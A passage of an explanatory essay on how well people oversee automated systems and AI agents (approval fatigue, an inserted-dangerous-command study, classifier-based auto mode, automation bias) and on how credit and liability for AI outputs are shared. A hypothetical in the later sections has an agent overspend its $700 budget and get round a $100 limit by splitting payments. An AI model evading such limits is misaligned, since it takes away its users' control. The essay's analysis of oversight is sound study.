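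Vasquez neglected a duty she was able to perform, which makes her a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their jobs with bad information. She had a clear view of the road, a brake pedal and three weeks of training. Uber's rules banned phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video. The Arizona State Law Journal article asks whether anyone in her situation could reasonably respond instantly, but the NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds largely resolves that question.

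That justifies blaming Vasquez, but Uber is also to blame, and her responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's. The NTSB notes that research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. Uber asked one person to do something that people predictably do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her phone, and seldom checked the camera.

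The crumple zone idea would apply more fully to a driver who glanced at the tablet for three seconds, as the job required, and looked up too late. She would have done what Uber told her to, but she could still have been blamed because she was at the wheel.

### Approving 97 requests out of 100

People who approve an AI agent's actions have a similar job to Vasquez's, since almost everything they review is harmless. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

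That sounds careless, but a high approval rate is also what a careful user would produce if nearly every request was safe. Suppose that an agent makes 200 requests a day and that 1% of them, or two, are harmful. Its user reads a fifth of the requests closely, without knowing in advance which are risky, and spots 80% of the harmful ones among those. The number of harmful requests that get through each day is, on average,

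2 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.7

This user approves about 99.8% of requests. A perfect reviewer, who stopped only the two harmful requests, would approve 99%. The approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though this user is nearly useless as a reviewer.

Reading all 200 requests would reduce the number of harmful requests that get through to an average of 0.4 a day, but at 30 seconds each it would take an hour and forty minutes a day. If software could pick out the 20 riskiest requests, and both harmful ones were among them, the user could get the same result by reading half as much as they do now.

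Other figures give a better idea of how people review. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though people have opinions about plans that they don't have about individual commands. The Decoder, describing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent somewhat more, which suggests that some of them have switched from approving actions to watching and interrupting.

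### A dangerous command in the middle

To measure attention directly, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

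Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to support a change to that product. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so developers guarding a real database would probably do better. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the people who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click.

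Even a careful user may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports of trouble partly to user review. In 80 of them, people had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. A user who reads that request, can't see the danger and approves it fits Elish's description much better than Vasquez does. Their approval is also weak evidence of what they consented to, for the same reason that ratification generally requires knowledge of the material facts.

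*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on software developers' own explanations to suggest that they may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. The study warns against software that treats past approvals as a guide to what a user wants. It recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone, to help people decide where to focus.

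In response to its results, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as risky. If the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, the user never approved it. They only chose the mode or left the default on, which is weak evidence that they accepted the loss. They might still be negligent, because Anthropic tells people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

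### What people let an agent do

Some users of shopping and email agents can't read code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the tasks.

Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action, and they allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went too far (40%). Some of those choices were sensible. For example, 30 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 let it read their recent bank transactions, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

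Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant did ask about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. They had seen fewer requests than the first group, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group. Still, participants in every group reported feeling in control, including those who had allowed the most.

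### Who overrules the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

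The strength of the bias varies from person to person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify targets, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgements than members of the public of similar age and education, and better at judging how far to trust the algorithm. The researchers think military training may explain the difference, but they can't prove it, because the cadets had volunteered and may have differed from the public in other ways.

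Experts also do better on work they know. Nine of the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

Training and motivation help, but they don't make it easy to watch a system that hardly ever fails. Vasquez's attention lapsed even though she was a trained professional in a job where a lapse could kill somebody.

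### What the AI Act asks of overseers and employers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this problem by requiring companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This safeguard is much like the second operator that Uber removed.

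Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A bank that expects one clerk to review 400 credit recommendations a day, at a minute each, will struggle to show that it has met this requirement, even if the clerk's name is on every decision.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Stand-alone systems include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

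Most shopping and coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category. The direct oversight duties probably won't apply to cars like Uber's either, because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws. The two articles also don't cover who compensates a victim when an overseer misses something.

### Paying for a defect that the user missed

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable to compensate people for harm caused by defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including standalone AI.

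Suppose a company sells a self-driving car with the faults of Uber's test car, and it hits a pedestrian in Madrid while its owner is watching television. Even if the owner is also to blame, the manufacturer can't use that to reduce what it owes the pedestrian, because the directive rules out such reductions when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers can be expected to foresee a user's lack of concentration. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the owner afterwards.

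The directive covers the destruction of personal data, but a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was careless. It would therefore give less help to a user who loses their own family photographs by approving an agent's request without reading it. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it doesn't help with the $480 cups, and businesses can't claim under it.

### Should the law require a human overseer?

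The policy scholar Ben Green thinks laws like Article 14 wrongly assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight in government. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and often fail to improve the overall result. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because an agency can answer objections by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that human.

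Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

Oversight rules are still worth keeping. A person can act on facts that never reached the system. If software flags a widower for hiding income, a caseworker who talks to him may learn that the money was his late wife's last pension payment. Oversight also gives him someone to appeal to who has the authority to reverse the decision. And if lawmakers dropped the rules without adopting Green's alternative, agencies would be free to automate the decision without the caseworker or the public review.

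The experiments support Green's claim that putting a person in front of a screen achieves little. They give less support to the idea that oversight can't work, because its quality varied widely with training, expertise and the kind of decision. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on, and installed a camera that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB considered these real improvements, though it said the changes to supervision only began to address the problem.

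Oversight rules could require the kind of evidence Green demands even before the rest of his proposal is adopted. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray display. A bank could slip known errors into its credit recommendations and record how many its reviewers catch. The results would also help assign blame after a real error. It may be fair to blame a reviewer for missing a kind of mistake that nine in ten reviewers catch, but if nine in ten miss it, the bank has given them a job that most people can't do.

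## Where the cases agree and differ: should credit and liability follow one rule?

The main cases can be compared by what somebody did, and by what they got or paid for it.

| Case | What the person or company did | Credit | Liability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urantia v. Maaherra* (1997) | Asked questions, arranged the answers | Thin copyright | Maaherra infringed by copying the book | The arrangement was creative |
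| *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) | Listed a machine as author | None | Not at issue | Authors must be human |
| *Allen v. Perlmutter* | Prompted at least 624 times, selected one picture | Office refused registration; Allen sued | Not at issue | Prompts gave too little control |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* (2025) | Regenerated parts of a picture over 35 times | Arrangement only | Not at issue | The artist chose and placed the parts |
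| *Li v. Liu* (2023) | Prompted, changed settings, selected | Whole picture | Liu owed 500 yuan for using it | Li's choices were intellectual input |
| Munich logos (2026) | Prompted repeatedly | None | Not at issue | Prompts did not visibly shape the logos |
| *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) | Selected other people's posts | Not at issue | None | Section 230 |
| *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) | Selected and tagged photos | Not at issue | Direct infringement | Moderators chose what to display |
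| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025) | Trained and ran a model that had stored lyrics | Not at issue | OpenAI, not its users | Simple prompts did not shift control to users |
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Signed a brief without checking it | Not at issue | $5,000 | No inquiry, then evasion |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | Put a chatbot on its website | Not at issue | C$650.88 | Carelessness about accuracy |
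| Tempe crash (2018) | Monitored a self-driving car | Not at issue | Driver pleaded guilty; Uber faced no charge | Driver was not watching the road |

None of these cases decided both credit and liability for the same person and the same output. Apart from *Thaler*, the decisions on credit all depended on whether human choices ended up in the work, such as the order of the revelations or the position of the cheese. They differed on how much human choice a prompt puts into the work. The decisions on liability mostly depended on who released the material or put the system into use, and often on how careful they had been. *Dirty World* is the exception, because Congress had excused a choice that would have led to liability under the common law.

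People disagree about whether the law ought to let someone lose a claim to authorship and still be liable for the same output.

### Twenty posters

Suppose the café owner asks an AI agent for 20 posters advertising a cake sale, each with a bear eating cake and a funny caption, and lets it spend $100 promoting the one the owner likes best. The owner picks number 14 and approves it for printing and posting online. Its caption names the baker next door and falsely says that the baker failed a hygiene inspection. The bear closely copies a protected character from a children's book the owner has never seen. The agent then spends $700 on advertising.

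Under current American law, the owner would probably have no copyright in the picture and could still have to pay over the caption, the bear and the advertising contracts. Publishing the caption without checking it is evidence of negligence. Section 230 might protect the owner for the online version but almost certainly not for the printed one. Printing the bear infringes copyright even if the owner took care. The advertising contracts probably bind the owner because the owner set the agent to work and gave it the means to pay.

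The owner's approval meant something different in each case. The caption and the bear were both on the screen. An accusation against a named person, like the one in the caption, is an obvious thing to check, but only somebody who knew the book would have recognised the bear. The overspending hadn't happened yet when the owner approved the choice. A rule that makes the owner responsible for whatever follows from the choice doesn't account for these differences.

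### Taking the benefit with the burden

One view is that credit and liability should go together, so that whoever claims the benefit of an output also bears the burden. Scientific journals already work roughly like this. They don't accept a chatbot as an author because it can't answer for the work. *Editorial policies of Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* notes that it also can't approve the final version. Mukherjee and Chang object to a new kind of property right in AI outputs partly because it would separate rights from responsibilities, such as the duty to warn people about a dangerous product or recall it.

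The principle works well when somebody claims to have written the caption, because they can then hardly refuse to answer for it. It works badly as a way to excuse people who aren't authors. If they owed nothing, the café owner would avoid all three bills by having contributed so little, and people could publish accusations most safely by letting a machine write them.

Supporters can answer that authorship isn't the only benefit. The poster brings in customers whether or not anyone owns the picture, so the business owner should be liable. That result is more sensible, but it makes liability depend on profit rather than credit. The provider also profits from the agent, so the principle doesn't settle which of them should pay.

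### The same steps for different purposes

In a more careful comparison, the law professor Shyamkrishna Balganesh argues in *Causing Copyright* (2017) that copyright mirrors tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation. He builds on the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who thought that in everyday morality people who can choose and act get credit for good outcomes and discredit for bad ones. Balganesh sees tort law as developing the idea of discredit, and copyright as developing the idea of credit.

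*Thirty Six Views of Copyright Authorship by Jackson Pollock* points out that any outcome has countless causes, which may stretch back to the Big Bang. In negligence cases, courts narrow them down by asking first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether the connection is close enough to justify liability. Suppose the owner of a faulty computer is driving it to a repair shop when another car hits them. The trip wouldn't have happened without the fault, but a court probably wouldn't hold the computer's manufacturer liable for the crash.

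Balganesh would have courts take two similar steps before calling someone an author. They would first ask whether the work would exist without that person, then rule out anyone who had too little control over the expression or whose contribution was out of proportion to the reward. His main example is the photographer David Slater, who left a camera on a tripod among macaques, and one of them took its own picture. The picture wouldn't exist without Slater, but under this test he isn't its author because he didn't direct the monkey. If he had trained it and told it what to do, he might have been the author.

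The café owner passes the first step for both credit and liability, since without the request there would be no poster and no libel. The answers differ at the second step. The agent designed the posters from a short request, so the owner had little control over the expression, and a copyright lasting until 70 years after the owner's death would be a large reward for picking number 14. But a false accusation that damages the baker's business is the sort of harm that checking a caption is meant to prevent.

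The owner had too little control over what the poster looked like to own it, but had complete control over whether anybody saw it, and so could still be liable for it. Similarly, if the macaque had injured a tourist with the camera, Slater might have owed compensation for leaving it within reach, but that wouldn't make him the author of the picture.

The best argument for two rules seems to be that copyright and liability have different purposes. Copyright is supposed to encourage people to create, and Balganesh doubts that the prospect of copyright had much influence on a work its maker barely controlled. Liability is supposed to encourage care and compensate victims. It can encourage care even in people who created nothing, since the café owner can check a caption without being able to draw a bear.

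### Does AI make blame easier to earn than credit?

Honoré treats credit and blame symmetrically, but in 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued that generative AI creates a credit–blame asymmetry. AI users can deserve full blame for bad outputs but only reduced credit for good ones. Good results take less effort and skill when a machine helps, while recklessness or negligence is enough for blame however the person produced the output. Klenk (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that, if this is right, people who rely more on AI risk more blame and stand to earn less praise.

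Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public agrees. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* analysed answers from 1,802 people: 463 in the United States, 448 in Britain, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Each read one version of a story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin either wrote the post without AI, used a standard language model, or used a personalised one further trained on Robin's own writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

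The table gives the differences in average ratings, with effect sizes in brackets. An effect size is the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | United States | Britain | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard AI against no AI | −24.7 (0.96) | −18.5 (0.74) | −11.8 (0.59) | No data |
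| Credit: personalised against standard AI | +17.6 (0.68) | +14.3 (0.58) | +5.1* (0.26) | +17.6 (0.68) |
| Blame: standard AI against no AI | +5.5* (0.33) | +11.4 (0.67) | −3.1* (0.20) | No data |
| Blame: personalised against standard AI | −2.7* (0.16) | +1.8* (0.11) | +5.3 (0.34) | +3.7* (0.18) |

Singapore has no figures for writing without AI because a programming error spoiled that part of the survey. In the other three countries, Robin got much less credit for using a standard model than for writing without AI, but not significantly less blame, as the asymmetry thesis predicts. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI. With a personalised model, Robin got about as much credit as for writing without AI. Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using personalised AI, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for participants' experience of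 AI and attitudes to technology.

Participants also gave more blame than credit in every version, including the one without AI, so the overall gap isn't evidence about AI, and blame and credit were measured on different scales. The study can't show how people would judge a careful user, because Robin always skims the post.

A second experiment suggests that the loss of credit may have little to do with machines. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) asked 602 people about a writer who received a low, medium or high level of help with a short novel from either a person or an AI. The participants came from the general public and had at least a bachelor's degree, according to *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*. The amount of help affected how far they saw the writer as the author and as responsible for the text, but whether the help came from a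 person or an AI did not. However, participants thought a human helper deserved more authorship and responsibility than an AI giving the same help, and that disclosing the human's help was more important.

If responsibility and authorship both fall as people get more help, the asymmetry between credit and blame may be weaker than its supporters think. But this experiment isn't a good test of blame, because the novel in it hadn't harmed anyone.

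In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 people, readers thought less of a writer's competence and trustworthiness after learning that AI had written some of the text. Earp and colleagues add that people may be reluctant to use AI, or to admit using it, if they still get the full blame when its output does harm. The Copyright Office's disclaimers depend on people admitting that they used AI.

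### What public opinion can settle

Some legal questions depend on what ordinary people think. Jurors may have to decide whether it was careless to approve the poster, and a defamation claim depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the caption. Surveys can help predict these judgments and help lawmakers see when people will find a rule unfair. Opinions about authorship seem fairly stable. Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen repeated a 2017–18 survey in 2024–25 and found only minor changes, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026).

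But a court can't decide from a credit rating of 70 out of 100 whether Robin should be able to stop other people from copying the post. Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, so their results can't show how people would divide the blame between a user and a provider.

American copyright law rejects some of the reasons participants gave. Several gave Robin little credit because using a standard model took little effort, but since *Feist*, effort has not been a basis for copyright. They gave more credit for personalised AI because it had learned from Robin's own work. If the café owner had trained the agent on ten years of hand-drawn posters, many people would think the owner deserved more credit for number 14. The Copyright Office would protect only the parts of the owner's own drawings that were still visible, since anyone may use a style. If lawmakers followed public opinion here, they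 would revive the "sweat of the brow" rule that O'Connor rejected.

### In proportion to control

Another proposal is to give people credit and blame according to how much control they had. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that making the final choice is not enough for authorship, and that a person's own reasons must shape the work as it develops. Those reasons can emerge along the way, but the person has to reflect on what the system offers, be able to reject its direction, and change what happens next. The café owner did none of this. If the owner had noticed that the first five bears looked smug, decided that a guilty bear would be funnier, and reworked the scene around that idea, the owner's claim to authorship would be much stronger.

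For liability, a jury can already divide a loss according to fault. If the baker lost $10,000 and a jury found the owner 30% responsible, the owner's share would be $3,000. Contributions to a creative work are harder to measure. Mukherjee and Chang think any attempt would end in arguments about things like the number of edits, though they suggest researchers might estimate the human share using the Shapley value.

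The Shapley value comes from game theory. It is the average of what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a judge would give the owner's own poster 10 points, the AI's unaided poster 40, and their joint poster 100. The owner adds 10 points by joining first and 60 by joining second, so the owner's share is

(10 + 60) ÷ 2 = 35

and the AI's is 65. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows how good a poster the owner would have made alone.

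The method gives a strange result for the libel. An unpublished caption does no damage, and without the caption the owner has nothing libellous to publish. Each therefore adds nothing by joining first and $10,000 by joining second, so each share is the average, $5,000. The shares would be the same if the owner had spent a week checking the claim with the health department, because the calculation measures how much each contributed to the damage, regardless of how careful they were.

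If liability is proportional to control, people can also reduce their liability by giving up control. An owner who let the agent publish without approval would owe the baker less. Supporters can avoid this by counting the control a person could reasonably have exercised. The owner could have checked the caption and put a firm limit on the payment card, but couldn't have done much about an unfamiliar bear. This approach is sensible and close to existing negligence law. But it can't be the rule for credit, because having had the chance to draw a picture doesn't make someone its author.

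### No longer asking who did what

Mukherjee and Chang propose a principle they call functional equivalence, under which the law would stop trying to separate the human's contribution from the AI's when reasonable records can't distinguish them. Copyright law would presume that the person who directed the process is the author if they kept records of prompts and edits and certified that they had reviewed and approved the result. In patent law, the inventor would be whoever directed the search, verified the result and put it into practice, even if the AI supplied the key idea. That would require a change in American law.

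The café owner might not benefit from Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, because the log contains a short request followed by 20 finished posters, and the owner's contribution is easy to tell apart from the generator's. Mukherjee and Chang accept that roles stay clear with ordinary image generators. Their proposal is for longer exchanges in which the person and the agent keep adapting to each other.

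Under the presumption, someone whose contribution is impossible to trace might do better than someone whose records show a small one. The record-keeping requirement partly addresses this, and an opponent could rebut the presumption with clear evidence that the AI had worked without "meaningful human orchestration". But a court would then have to decide how much human direction is meaningful, which is much the same question it has to answer now.

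The certificate would usefully connect credit with liability. If the owner certified having reviewed the whole poster, the baker's lawyer could produce that certificate in court. The rest of the proposal often separates credit from liability. Copyright would go to the person who directed the work, while developers and the organisations that deploy AI would bear much of the liability. For widespread smaller harms, Mukherjee and Chang suggest no-fault funds like the American one for vaccine injuries. The owner could end up with the copyright while the provider or a fund paid for harm caused by the advertising. Credit and liability would then follow different rules, which may be a good arrangement.

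### Looking past the person who chose

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, focus on liability. They argue that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards, such as what a reasonable company would have done. When a human defames a public figure, the victim must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This rule keeps fear of lawsuits from silencing people who have something worthwhile to say. Because a program has no freedom of speech to protect, Ayres and Balkin would treat a model that falsely accuses people of crimes like a defective product, and would require its designers to choose training data carefully, test the model, filter its outputs and warn users.

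Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the baker could sue the provider if it had neglected those precautions. The baker could also sue the café owner, because users who publish AI text must take reasonable steps to check it. Ayres and Balkin expected that some models might eventually become reliable enough to trust without checking. Even with a much better model, a phone call about a hygiene inspection takes little effort compared with the damage a false accusation can do.

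The owner would probably have to pay for the advertising, because on their view people can't escape a contract by saying they didn't know what their AI agent was doing. As for the bear, they would let AI companies claim fair use only if those companies had taken reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as filtering out close matches to the training data. That would give the provider a reason to filter out the bear before the owner saw it. It is less clear how they would treat an owner who printed it in good faith.

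Providers who fear negligence claims might block true accusations along with false ones, for example by refusing to discuss a senator's criminal record. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious speaker just because other people want to listen. That doesn't fully address the worry about losing true information. Their own standard supports a better reply, since reasonable care doesn't require a filter that blocks everything risky.

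Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law should sometimes treat an AI's actions as intentional, depending on the legal purpose. They point to experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. If the café owner's agent got around a $100 limit by splitting the $700 into seven payments, that would look more like a plan than a mistake. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the provider could still be liable if a reasonable company would have foreseen and prevented this.

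Gervais and Nay don't want to make AI systems legal persons. Neither does Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She points out that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. If the agent became a legal person, the baker would still need to find a human who could answer for it and money to pay the damages.
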